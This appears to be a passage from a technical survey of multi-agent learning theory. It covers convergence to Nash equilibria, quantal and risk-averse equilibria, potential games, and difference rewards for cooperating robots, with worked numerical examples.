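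The other feature is a strong definition of convergence. Biggar and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Convergence.** From every starting policy, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.
- **Uniform convergence.** In addition, some quantity falls at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. Mathematicians call this quantity a Lyapunov function.
- **Global convergence.** In addition, play stays put at every equilibrium, and the falling quantity has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

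The theorem rules out only global convergence. Uniform convergence is possible in every game with a simple rule that picks one equilibrium and moves the agents straight towards it from wherever they are. This rule ends at an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one, so the result about approximate equilibria must also assume a strong form of convergence. There is therefore no topological obstacle for a designer who only needs the agents to reach some equilibrium.

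For non-degenerate games, Biggar and colleagues also describe a rule under which every equilibrium is a resting point. Such games have an odd number of equilibria, so the rule can cut the space of joint policies into slices with one equilibrium for each slice and one for each boundary between slices. Play moves towards the slice's equilibrium inside a slice and towards the boundary's equilibrium on a boundary. Near a boundary, the rule blends the two directions to keep the motion continuous.

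Neither rule helps an agent that does not already know the equilibria. One step of the straight-line rule reveals a line with an equilibrium on it, and Biggar and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. A fast way to compute that step would therefore give a fast way to find a Nash equilibrium. This is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, so a fast version of the rule would imply P = PPAD, meaning that every problem in the class has an efficient solution. Most computer scientists doubt this. A fast version of the slicing rule would imply NP = RP, which would give efficient randomised algorithms for all problems in NP.

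These arguments cover two families of rules. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for every rule with efficiently computable steps: if any such rule converges to equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. This doesn't follow directly from the hardness of computing equilibria, since a rule with efficiently computable steps might need exponentially many of them. They prove a weaker version for rules that also have an efficiently computable Lyapunov function. If such a rule converged in every game, then PPAD would equal CLS, a class that researchers believe is smaller.

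The full conjecture was open when they published it in February 2026, and they explain why it may be hard to prove. The usual method would treat the learning rule as a black box, query its next step at various policies, and compute an equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary can answer every query with a tiny step that the method could have computed without the query, then construct a convergent rule that fits all the answers, so this method cannot succeed unless P = PPAD.

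A computer can immediately list the equilibria of a small game like the two-robot example. Computational hardness matters in large games and in Markov games, where even a weaker target is difficult to compute.

### The extra difficulty of Markov games

No-regret learners reach coarse correlated equilibria on average in repeated matrix games, but this guarantee may not carry over to games with many states. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in discounted Markov games, even with two agents. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi cite this result in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) as one reason to look for a different target.

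The difficulty comes from requiring a stationary policy. If the game ends after a fixed number of steps, one can solve the last step as a matrix game, use its values to solve the step before, and work back to the start, but the resulting policy usually depends on how many steps remain. A stationary policy has to be right at every step at once, and the returns that determine whether it is right depend on the policy itself.

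*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) had already shown a related failure in value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated returns and solves each state as a matrix game with those estimates as payoffs. The paper constructs small games in which this procedure never settles on a stationary equilibrium, although one exists. The procedure can instead settle into a cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents rotate through a fixed sequence of policies and none gains by deviating. Anyone who knows the sequence can predict which policies the agents will use, but the agents don't meet a requirement for stationary policies.

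To get a guarantee, a designer therefore has to restrict the game, weaken the target, or assume more about the agents. One way to restrict the game is to choose rewards that make it a potential game. Weakening the target means seeking a guarantee about average play instead of the policies in use.

### What each assumption about the agents secures

| Assumption about the agents | What it secures | What it leaves open |
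|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | If play settles, it settles on a Nash equilibrium. Action frequencies converge in two-agent zero-sum games | Play can cycle, as in Shapley's game, and a tiny change in rewards can reverse a choice |
| No regret | Average play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria of any repeated matrix game | The policies in use can cycle or become chaotic |
| Gradient following | Under the conditions given earlier, learning can stop only at a Nash equilibrium | Learning may never stop, as in matching pennies |
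| Noisy (quantal) response | With enough noise, there is one equilibrium, and it shifts smoothly as rewards change | The amount of noise required depends on the rewards |
| Noise with risk aversion | Some levels of noise and caution make an equilibrium computable whatever the rewards | The equilibrium may be far from what the original rewards favour |
| Forward-looking strategy | Cooperation can be an equilibrium in repeated games where one-round play rules it out | There are more equilibria, and agents must predict how others will respond |

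Stronger assumptions about rationality do not always give stronger guarantees. No-regret learners meet an exacting standard of competence, but Milionis and colleagues cite work showing that one such algorithm, follow-the-regularized-leader, is not even locally stable at equilibria in which some agent randomises, in effectively all matrix games. A designer who expects no-regret learners to settle should aim for an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Changing the algorithm helps in zero-sum games, where methods such as optimistic mirror descent and extragradient converge. Both correct each step with an estimate of how the payoffs will change.

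Foresight adds equilibria to the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both agents cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. With discount factor $\gamma$, continued cooperation is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting earns 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worth $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so cooperation is an equilibrium when $\gamma \ge 1/2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. But permanent defection by both agents is also an equilibrium at every value of $\gamma$, so a designer who assumes foresight still has to exclude that outcome.

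### Noisy choice and the size of rewards

A quantal response is a noisy best response: the agent takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the corresponding equilibrium in 1995. In its most common form, the logit response, agent $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability

$$\pi_i(a_i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i})}}{\sum_{a_i'} e^{\lambda u_i(a_i', \pi_{-i})}},$$

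where $u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i})$ is the action's expected reward and $\lambda$ is the agent's precision. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches an exact best response. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that an agent behaves this way if it maximises its expected reward plus $1/\lambda$ times the entropy of its policy. Many reinforcement learning algorithms include such an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, so the model describes some artificial agents as well as fallible people.

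Consider two agents that each earn 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and nothing otherwise. If the partner plays A with probability $q$, action A is worth $q$ and action B is worth $1-q$. The agent therefore plays A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(2q - 1)}}.$$

Write $x = 2p - 1$ and $y = 2q - 1$ for how far each agent leans towards A, on a scale from −1 to 1. The response becomes $x = \tanh(\lambda y/2)$, and in equilibrium $y = \tanh(\lambda x/2)$ as well. This response is an increasing function, so the two agents must lean equally, and the equilibria are the solutions of

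$$x = \tanh(\lambda x/2).$$

The curve on the right has slope $\lambda/2$ at zero and flattens on either side. If $\lambda \le 2$, it meets the line $x$ only at zero, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose at random. If $\lambda > 2$, it meets the line at two more points, where both agents favour A or both favour B.

The threshold also determines whether learning leads back to random play. Suppose both agents start by playing A with probability 0.9 and repeatedly respond to each other. At $\lambda = 1$, the probability falls to 0.69, then 0.59, then 0.55, and continues towards 0.5. At $\lambda = 3$, it rises to about 0.93 and stays there. Random play is still an equilibrium at $\lambda = 3$, but any small deviation from it grows by half at each step.

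Rewards are always multiplied by $\lambda$ in the formula, so multiplying every reward by 3 makes agents with $\lambda = 1$ behave as agents with $\lambda = 3$ did before. The game then has three equilibria instead of one, although its Nash equilibria have not changed. Rescaling rewards without adjusting the entropy bonus can therefore change whether learning settles and where. Adding 3 to every reward would have no effect, because only differences between rewards matter.

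Agents noisy enough to have only one equilibrium can earn less. At $\lambda = 1$, the agents match half the time and earn 0.5 on average. At $\lambda = 3$, they match about 87% of the time if they reach either of the good equilibria. The reward at $\lambda = 1$ is so low because A and B are equally rewarding, so a noisy agent has no reason to favour one. In the earlier game with 3 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, agents with $\lambda = 1$ again have one equilibrium, but both choose A about 94% of the time. A second stable equilibrium, in which both usually choose B, appears only once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.6. Noise can therefore remove a bad equilibrium while preserving most of the reward, if the rewards distinguish the good outcome clearly enough.

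The matching game has a threshold of 2 and the unequal game a threshold of about 3.6. Mazumdar and colleagues object to quantal response because the noise needed for tractable computation depends in this way on the structure of the game, which the designer may not know in advance.

### Adding risk aversion

Mazumdar and colleagues remove this dependence by making the agents cautious as well as noisy. In their risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each of two agents minimises the cost

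$$f_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \max_{p}\left\{-\pi_i^{\top} R_i\, p - \frac{1}{\tau_i} D(p, \pi_{-i})\right\} + \varepsilon_i\, \nu(\pi_i).$$

$R_i$ is the agent's table of rewards. Inside the braces, an imaginary adversary replaces the partner's policy $\pi_{-i}$ with a worse one, $p$, and incurs a penalty $D$ for the difference. A larger $\tau_i$ reduces the penalty and makes the agent more cautious. The function $\nu$ penalises policies that are too decisive, so $\varepsilon_i$ measures noise. If $\nu$ is negative entropy, $\varepsilon_i$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$. At equilibrium, neither agent can lower its objective by changing only its own policy.

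When $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a cautious agent values an uncertain reward $u$ at $-\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\tau u}]$ instead of at its average. In Stag Hunt, for example, an agent that hunts stag earns 4 if its partner does too and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always earns 2. If the partner hunts stag 80% of the time, hunting stag earns 3.2 on average. An agent with $\tau = 0.5$ values hunting stag at 2.35 and still prefers it to hare, but an agent with $\tau = 1$ values it at 1.54 and hunts hare.

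The main result for two agents is the condition

$$\varepsilon_1 \tau_1 \, \varepsilon_2 \tau_2 \ge 1.$$

When this condition holds, the agents can compute an equilibrium by no-regret learning whatever the rewards are. Mazumdar and colleagues prove this for the Kullback–Leibler penalty with a log-barrier, $\nu(\pi) = -\sum_a \log \pi(a)$, and for the reversed divergence with negative entropy.

The proof treats each imaginary adversary as a player, so a two-agent game becomes a four-player game. Each agent's reward appears with a minus sign in its own cost and a plus sign in its adversary's cost, so the two cancel when added. The same cancellation makes zero-sum games easy to solve. The remaining terms involve only noise and caution. The condition above then ensures that the average policies in any coarse correlated equilibrium of the four-player game form an equilibrium of the original two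 agents' adjusted game.

Reward scale no longer affects the guarantee. Given the form of the cost, multiplying all rewards by 3 has the same effect as multiplying $\tau_i$ by 3 and dividing $\varepsilon_i$ by 3, which leaves the product $\varepsilon_i\tau_i$ unchanged. The larger rewards still make the agents more decisive and more cautious.

The result covers only average policies, so the policies in use may keep changing, and it does not ensure that the equilibrium is unique. With more than two agents, each agent's noise must be at least the sum of thresholds, one set by each other agent's level of caution. For identical agents, the required noise grows in proportion to the number of partners. Mazumdar and colleagues extend the method to Markov games of fixed length by working backwards from the last step.

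### Discounted games and large state spaces

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, take up uniqueness and games without a fixed end. They use the four-player game again and collect everyone's policies in a vector $z$. Let $F(z)$ list how each player's cost changes with its own policy. The game is strongly monotone if, for some $\alpha > 0$ and all $z$ and $z'$,

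$$(z - z')^{\top}\big(F(z) - F(z')\big) \ge \alpha \lVert z - z' \rVert^2.$$

Strong monotonicity gives a single equilibrium. It also ensures that when the rewards change, the equilibrium policies move by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A larger $\alpha$ makes the multiple smaller. Whether the inequality holds depends on the noise and risk penalties but not on the rewards.

Their Q-learning algorithm keeps an estimated return for each agent, state and joint action. At every update, it treats the estimates in each state as a matrix game, computes that game's risk-averse quantal equilibrium, and uses the equilibrium values to revise the estimates. Because every matrix game has one equilibrium, the update is always well defined. Zhang and Mazumdar prove that the estimates converge if

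$$\gamma \le \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + 2L\left(\sqrt{|A_1|} + \sqrt{|A_2|}\right)},$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of actions of agent $i$ and $L$ limits how fast the risk penalty can change. With two actions each and $\alpha = L$, the discount factor can be at most 0.15.

The assumptions conflict. The convergence theorem requires the risk penalty to satisfy the triangle inequality, while strong monotonicity requires it to be strongly convex. The penalty cannot do both, because strong convexity would make its values for the two halves of a straight path add up to less than its value for the whole, which the triangle inequality rules out. The proof still works if the triangle inequality is replaced by a requirement that the penalty change at most $L$ times as fast as the partner's policy. Even then, $\alpha$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}L$. Two different pure policies are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the penalty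 between them is at least $\alpha$ by strong convexity and at most $\sqrt{2}L$ by the limit on its rate of change. When each agent has two actions, the guarantee can therefore hold only for $\gamma \le 0.2$, regardless of the noise. At $\gamma = 0.2$, a reward two steps away counts only 4% as much as an immediate one.

This is a sufficient condition, so the algorithm may also converge for more patient agents, but Zhang and Mazumdar report no experiments. The algorithm also needs both agents' estimated returns and an equilibrium solver in every state, so it does not describe two agents that learn separately from their own rewards.

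Uniqueness creates a further problem for the two-robot specification. The reward table stays the same if the two robots are exchanged and the labels left and right are swapped. If the robots are equally noisy and equally cautious, a unique equilibrium must also stay the same under this change. Robot 1 then goes left exactly as often as robot 2 goes right, so both go left at most a quarter of the time. The specification requires each robot to take its part in a shared direction with probability at least 0.98. No equilibrium concept that treats the robots and directions alike can meet this requirement with a single equilibrium. The designer has to break this symmetry, for instance by giving a slightly higher reward for passing on the left.

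Gonzales and colleagues extend the approach to games with many states, any number of agents and a fixed episode length $H$. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features, so the learner estimates $d$ weights instead of a value for every state. Over $K$ episodes, the total amount agents could have gained by deviating, measured by the adjusted objective, grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K d^3 H^3}$. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore halves the average possible gain per episode, down to a minimum set by errors in estimating risk and solving each state's game.

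Such estimates are always slightly wrong, so an equilibrium that changes smoothly with them is preferable. Gonzales and colleagues give the example of a matching game that pays 1 if both agents choose A and $\alpha$ if both choose B. A rule that selects the better Nash equilibrium jumps from A to B as $\alpha$ passes 1, so an error of 0.01 can reverse both policies. Quantal agents with $\lambda = 1$ hardly react to such an error. If A pays 1.01 and B pays 0.99, each agent chooses A about 50.5% of the time. Uniqueness also depends on enough noise and risk aversion, although Gonzales and colleagues describe their equilibrium as unique by construction. With $\lambda = 3$ and negligible risk aversion, the game still has three equilibria when both actions pay 1.

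Their experiments measure how much return agents lose by being cautious. In a version of Stag Hunt on a 9-by-9 grid, the less cautious agents learned to hunt stag together and earned a team return near 60. The most cautious agents settled on hare and earned about 20. When the partner then deviated at random, the hare hunters kept a larger share of their original return. They could still have earned less than the stag hunters, who would have to lose two-thirds of their return before they fell to 20.

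Results were more favourable in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup in a cramped kitchen. Moderate caution reduced returns only slightly when agents played with their training partners. When the partner took a fixed, unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return. Agents trained with Nash equilibria, less cautious agents, and noisy agents without risk aversion all kept less than 40%, so noise alone did not produce the robustness.

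### Are these agents plausible?

The size of the rewards determines how strict the condition $\varepsilon_1\tau_1\varepsilon_2\tau_2 \ge 1$ is. Suppose both agents have the same noise and caution, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agents use the log-barrier with the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The table shows how often an agent picks an action that always gives a reward of 1 over one that always gives 0, the least caution that the condition allows, and how much such an agent values an even chance of 1 or 0 that depends on its partner.

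| Noise $\varepsilon$ | Picks the better action | Least caution $\tau$ | Value of an even chance of 1 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 10 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 50 | 0.014 |

An agent that reliably takes the better action must be so cautious that it would choose a certain reward of 0.02 over a 50% chance of 1. A moderately cautious agent makes an obvious mistake more than a third of the time. The condition applies to the product for both agents, so one can be reliable and nearly risk-neutral if its partner is very noisy or very cautious, but they can't both be reliable and nearly risk-neutral.

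Mazumdar and colleagues argue that real people fall within the range. For 13 two-by-two games from laboratory experiments, they found values of noise and caution that satisfy the condition and reproduce people's average play to within 1%. This is weak evidence, because each game has only two numbers to match, the frequency of one action for each player, and the model has four adjustable parameters. People's average choices are compatible with the condition, but less noise and caution might fit them equally well.

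In their grid-world experiment, a task with several states, two such agents crossed a 6-by-6 grid beside a cliff and slipped more often when they were close together. With one setting that met the condition, the second agent kept out of the first one's way and did not reach its goal. With another, both reached their goals by a riskier route, and the first waited in a corner until the second had passed. The guarantee covers both settings, so a designer has to check the resulting behaviour against the original rewards.

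A designer who also writes the agents can set their noise and caution to satisfy the condition and accept the lost reward, whether or not people behave that way. If other people supply the agents, the designer has to estimate how those agents behave. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) offer one possible measure, using "rationality" for the quality of single actions. At each step, they compare the value of the agent's action with that of the best action in the environment where the agent is deployed, and they add up the shortfalls. Their theory concerns one agent in its environment, so in a game the measure would make sense only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. The condition also requires separate values for noise and caution, and the measure would not show which of them caused an agent's losses.

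## Choosing rewards under which independent learners settle

Designers can often choose rewards that make independent learners settle, without controlling how noisy or cautious the learners are. Suppose two robots each choose a zone to search. Zone A is worth 6 to the team and zone B is worth 4. Each zone counts only once, even if both robots search it, so the best team score is 10, with one robot in each zone. The table shows what each robot receives under four reward schemes, with robot 1's reward first.

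| Zones chosen | Team score | Full value | Equal split | Common reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 10 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 10, 10 | 6, 4 |
| B, A | 10 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 10, 10 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

If the designer rewards each robot with the full value of its zone, A is the better choice whatever the other robot does, so both choose A and the team gets 6.

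A difference reward gives each robot the team score minus the score the team would have had without that robot. If both robots search A, removing one leaves the score at 6, so each gets 0. If they split up, removing the robot in A lowers the score from 10 to 4, so that robot gets 6. The robot in B gets 4 by the same calculation. Each robot's best response is now to search the zone the other is not searching, and the team scores 10.

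Splitting a zone's value between the robots in it also works with these numbers, but not in general. If zone B were worth only 2, a robot would earn 3 by sharing A and 2 by searching B alone. Both would choose A, and the team would get 6 instead of 8. Under difference rewards, moving to B would still raise a robot's reward from 0 to 2.

The difference reward works for any team score. Write $G(a)$ for the score and $G(a_{-i})$ for the score without agent $i$:

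$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(a_{-i}).$$

When agent $i$ changes its action, the last term stays the same because it does not involve agent $i$, so the agent's reward changes by the same amount as the team score. For example, if both robots are in A and robot 2 moves to B, its reward rises from 0 to 4 and the team score rises from 6 to 10. The same argument holds if the designer replaces the agent's action with a fixed default instead of removing the agent.

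### Game potentials

A game potential is a single function $\Phi$ of the joint action that tracks every agent's gains. Whenever any agent $i$ switches from an action $b$ to an action $c$ while the others keep to $a_{-i}$,

$$\Phi(c, a_{-i}) - \Phi(b, a_{-i}) = u_i(c, a_{-i}) - u_i(b, a_{-i}).$$

The team score is a potential under both common and difference rewards. But a game can also have a potential that conflicts with the team score. If each robot's reward is the full value of the zone it chooses, the game has a potential equal to the sum of the robots' rewards, which is 12 when both choose A and 10 when they split up. The prisoner's dilemma also has a potential, which is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 if one agent defects, and 3 for mutual defection. A designer therefore has to check both that a potential exists and that the team score rises with it.

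Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who set out the theory of potential games in 1996, gave a test for whether a game has a potential. It takes two agents and two actions for each, and holds everyone else's action fixed. The first agent changes its action, then the second does, then the first changes back, and then the second changes back. The game has a potential exactly when the moving agent's gains and losses at each step add up to zero for every such cycle.

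Under the difference rewards, if both robots start in A, robot 1 gains 4 by moving to B, and robot 2 then loses 6 by moving to B. Robot 1 gains 6 by returning to A, and robot 2 loses 4 by returning to A. These changes sum to 0, as a potential requires. In matching pennies, the losing agent can always gain 2 by switching. Four such moves return the agents to where they started with a total gain of 8, so no potential exists. With two agents and three actions each, there are nine cycles to check.

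In a finite potential game, every sequence of improving moves must end. Each move raises the potential $\Phi$, so play never returns to an earlier joint action, and there are only finitely many joint actions. Play therefore ends at a Nash equilibrium in which no agent randomises. If each move raises $\Phi$ by at least $\delta$ and the values of $\Phi$ lie in an interval of length $R$, this takes at most $R/\delta$ moves.

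The argument requires agents to change their policies one at a time. Suppose both robots are in A under difference rewards and both switch to the best response at the same time. They meet in B, then both return to A, and they can keep alternating forever with rewards of 0. Agents that learn simultaneously therefore have to change their policies in small steps.

The designer can still give agents some individual rewards. Adding a term to an agent's reward that depends only on the other agents' actions leaves the potential unchanged. Penalizing an agent for its own action, such as for the fuel it uses, subtracts that penalty from the potential. This is the correct adjustment if using fuel also makes the team worse off.

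### Games with several states

In a Markov game, the same condition has to hold for long-run returns. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define a Markov potential game by requiring that, whenever two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ only in the policy of one agent $i$,

$$\Phi^{\pi'}(s) - \Phi^{\pi}(s) = V_i^{\pi'}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

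Every such potential game provably has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. Games in which all agents share a common reward are always potential games, because the shared return is itself the potential.

Checking the rewards state by state is not enough. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two agents and two states, in which the first agent receives 2 per step in state 0 and the second receives 2 per step in state 1. Each receives nothing in the other state, and their actions do not affect their immediate rewards, so each state trivially passes the cycle test. But the game stays in the same state if the agents choose matching actions and switches otherwise. In state 0, the first agent wants to match and the second wants to differ, so they are playing matching pennies over the next state.

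The returns fail the cycle test. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and both agents randomise evenly whenever they are in state 1. Starting from state 0, the agents get returns of 20 and 0 if their actions always match in that state, and about 7.6 and 12.4 if their actions always differ. In either case, the agent with the lower return can gain about 12.4 by switching its action, so the gains around a four-step cycle add up to about 50.

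One sufficient condition for a Markov potential game is that every state has a potential and the agents' actions do not affect the transitions. Another allows actions to affect transitions but restricts the part of each reward that depends on the other agents. Leonardos and colleagues also construct a Markov potential game that contains a zero-sum state. One step after the agents leave that state, each receives the reward the other earned there, scaled up to offset discounting. This removes the conflict by making their total rewards over the two steps equal.

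### Convergence of independent policy gradient

In a Markov potential game, agents can learn from their own rewards without seeing one another's. Leonardos and colleagues prove that independent policy gradient reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with tolerance $\varepsilon$. The proof has three steps:

1. The gradient of an agent's return with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that policy. Simultaneous learning by all the agents is therefore gradient ascent on one function.
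2. The gradient of $\Phi$ changes smoothly. With a small enough step size, each update raises $\Phi$ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared change in the policies. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, some update must be small.
3. A small update means that no agent's gradient offers much improvement. With the other policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which a policy with almost no local improvement is close to the best one. The joint policy is therefore an approximate equilibrium.

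With exact gradients, the number of updates needed is

$$T = \frac{16\,n\gamma D^2 S A_{\max}\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any agent has, and $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential. The factor $D$ measures how unevenly different policies visit the states. With two agents, two states, two actions each, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $D = \Phi_{\max} = 1$, the bound is about 1.2 billion updates. This is a worst case, but a bound this large guarantees little about practical training times. If agents estimate gradients from samples, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 64.

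The theorem also guarantees only that some joint policy during the run is an approximate equilibrium, not that the last one is. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves last-iterate convergence for a different update, natural policy gradient. This update multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta A_i(s,a_i)/(1-\gamma)}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The advantage $A_i(s,a_i)$ is how much more the action is worth than the agent's current policy in that state. In a game with one state, the update is multiplicative weights.

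The step size must satisfy

$$\eta < \frac{(1-\gamma)^3}{27\,n^2A_{\max}^2M},$$

where $M$ is at least 1 and again measures how unevenly policies visit states. For two agents with two actions each and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is at most about 0.0000023. Fox and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger steps made the same kind of update chaotic even in potential games with one state. Their proof gives no rate of convergence, and different starting policies can lead to different equilibria, including poor ones.

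Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, reduce the number of updates from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$. Making the tolerance ten times smaller then takes about ten times as many updates instead of a hundred. Their result concerns the average over the run of the most any agent could gain by deviating, and it requires four conditions:

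- The agents know the exact values of their current policies.
- Every state has some chance of occurring under every policy.
- The stationary points of learning are isolated, so no continuous set of policies leaves the learning rule at rest.
- As learning converges, every agent's best action in every state stays better than its next best by some positive margin.

In the zone game with difference rewards, this margin is 4 once the robots have split up, because the robot in B would lose 4 by moving and the robot in A would lose 6. The faster rate applies only after a finite but unspecified number of updates, and a smaller margin weakens the bound. In a test with three agents and randomly generated common rewards, Sun and colleagues found that the margin approached a positive value, but they acknowledge that it is zero in some games. A designer can help by avoiding exact ties between actions.

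### Approximate potentials and limited information

Real rewards seldom fit a potential exactly. In a Markov α-potential game, a change of policy by one agent changes its return and the potential by amounts that differ by at most $\alpha$:

$$\Big|\big(V_i^{\pi'} - V_i^{\pi}\big) - \big(\Phi^{\pi'} - \Phi^{\pi}\big)\Big| \le \alpha.$$

If no agent can raise $\Phi$ by changing its policy, no agent can gain more than $\alpha$ by doing so. Suppose sensor errors in the zone game change each robot's measured reward by up to 0.5, depending on which zones the robots chose. A robot's measured gain from moving is then off by at most 1. Under difference rewards, every move gains or loses at least 4, so these errors never make a harmful move look beneficial.

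*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies agents that see the state and their own realised costs but not one another's policies or payoffs. If the agents hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, the bound on the average gain available from deviating includes a term that shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps. If they update continually from single observations, this term shrinks roughly as $T^{-2/15}$. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps in the first setting and about 180 times as many in the second. The bounds also include terms for $\alpha$ and for bias in the agents' estimates, which do not shrink however long the agents learn.

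Agents often cannot see the full state either. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers agents whose actions affect only their own states, though their rewards depend on everyone. Each agent receives noisy observations of its own state and acts on a window of recent observations and actions. For this to work, old information must lose its relevance, so each new observation must shrink the difference between any two beliefs about the state to at most $1-\rho$ times its previous size. At $\rho = 0.3$, less than 3% of an initial difference remains after ten steps.

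Cutting off older history makes an exact potential approximate, and keeping a longer window of history improves the approximation. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that the agents can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium without communicating. The resources required do not grow exponentially with the number of agents, but they do grow faster than any polynomial in the required accuracy.

The guarantee is weaker when agents have separate dynamics but their rewards have no potential. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) shows that if each agent controls only its own state, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium under arbitrary rewards. For the policies in use to converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, the game must also satisfy a stability condition.

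### Alignment and sensitivity

A potential ensures that learning can settle, but learning may still be slow if agents cannot tell which of their actions helped. This is the credit assignment problem. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who developed difference rewards, proposed two tests of an agent's reward:

- **Alignment.** Whenever a change of action raises the agent's reward, it also raises the team score, and whenever it lowers the reward, it lowers the score.
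- **Sensitivity.** The agent's reward depends strongly on its own action compared with the actions of the others.

Rewarding each robot with the full value of its zone maximizes sensitivity, because the reward depends only on the robot's own choice. But it fails on alignment, because if robot 2 is in A, robot 1 gains 2 by moving from B to A while the team loses 4.

A common reward has the opposite problem. It is perfectly aligned because it is the team score, but every other agent's behaviour also affects it. Suppose each of $n$ robots adds 1 to the score if it chooses the better of two actions. One robot tries each action $m$ times while the others choose at random, then compares the average scores. The true difference is 1, but the other robots add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(n-1)/(2m)}$. To reduce this noise to a third of the true difference, the robot needs 9 tries of each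 action in a team of three and 450 in a team of 101. With a difference reward, it needs only one try of each, because subtracting the score the team would get without the robot removes the others' contributions.

Low sensitivity does not make an individual reward the better choice. Maisonhaute and colleagues compare individual and shared rewards in a foraging task from MARLKIT, their software for building multi-agent experiments. Two agents collect resources, and each time step carries a small penalty. They argue that a shared reward favours dividing the resources to finish quickly. With individual rewards, an agent may do better by taking a resource near the other agent before returning for its own, even though the task takes longer. They report no results for this comparison.

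In a small example of this conflict, robot 1 starts at position 0 on a line, robot 2 starts at 11, and resources lie at −2 and 5. Each resource is worth 10, and each time step costs 1 until both are collected. If each robot takes the resource on its own side, they finish in 6 steps. Robot 1 can instead reach the resource at 5 one step before robot 2 and then go back for the other, finishing in 12 steps. With individual rewards, robot 1 earns 8 by taking both resources and 4 by sharing the work. With a shared reward, the robots earn 14 if they share the work and 8 if robot 1 takes both.

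Maisonhaute and colleagues tested four reward models on a related task, in which agents collect resources from production units with limited stock. They changed nothing else, and the agents' total reward differed substantially between the models.

### Learning from difference rewards

Difference rewards aim to keep the alignment of a shared reward and improve its sensitivity. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, combine them with policy gradient. In place of the score without the agent, they subtract the average score over the actions that the agent might have taken, a version they credit to Wolpert and Tumer:

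$$\Delta R_i = R(s,a) - \sum_{b_i} \pi_i(b_i \mid s)\,R(s, b_i, a_{-i}).$$

Suppose robot 2 is in A and robot 1 is equally likely to choose either zone. The average team score is 8, so robot 1 receives −2 for choosing A and 2 for choosing B. Under a common reward, it would receive 6 for A and 10 for B.

The calculation requires the team's reward function, so Castellini and colleagues test one version that is given the function and another that learns it with a neural network. They compare both with COMA, an earlier method that takes differences of estimated long-run returns instead of immediate rewards. In a task where rovers spread out over landmarks, COMA and the version with learned rewards did well with three agents but fell short with eight, while the version given the reward function still learned good policies. In a pursuit task, the learned rewards were accurate enough to match or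 nearly match the known ones, while COMA struggled with eight agents.

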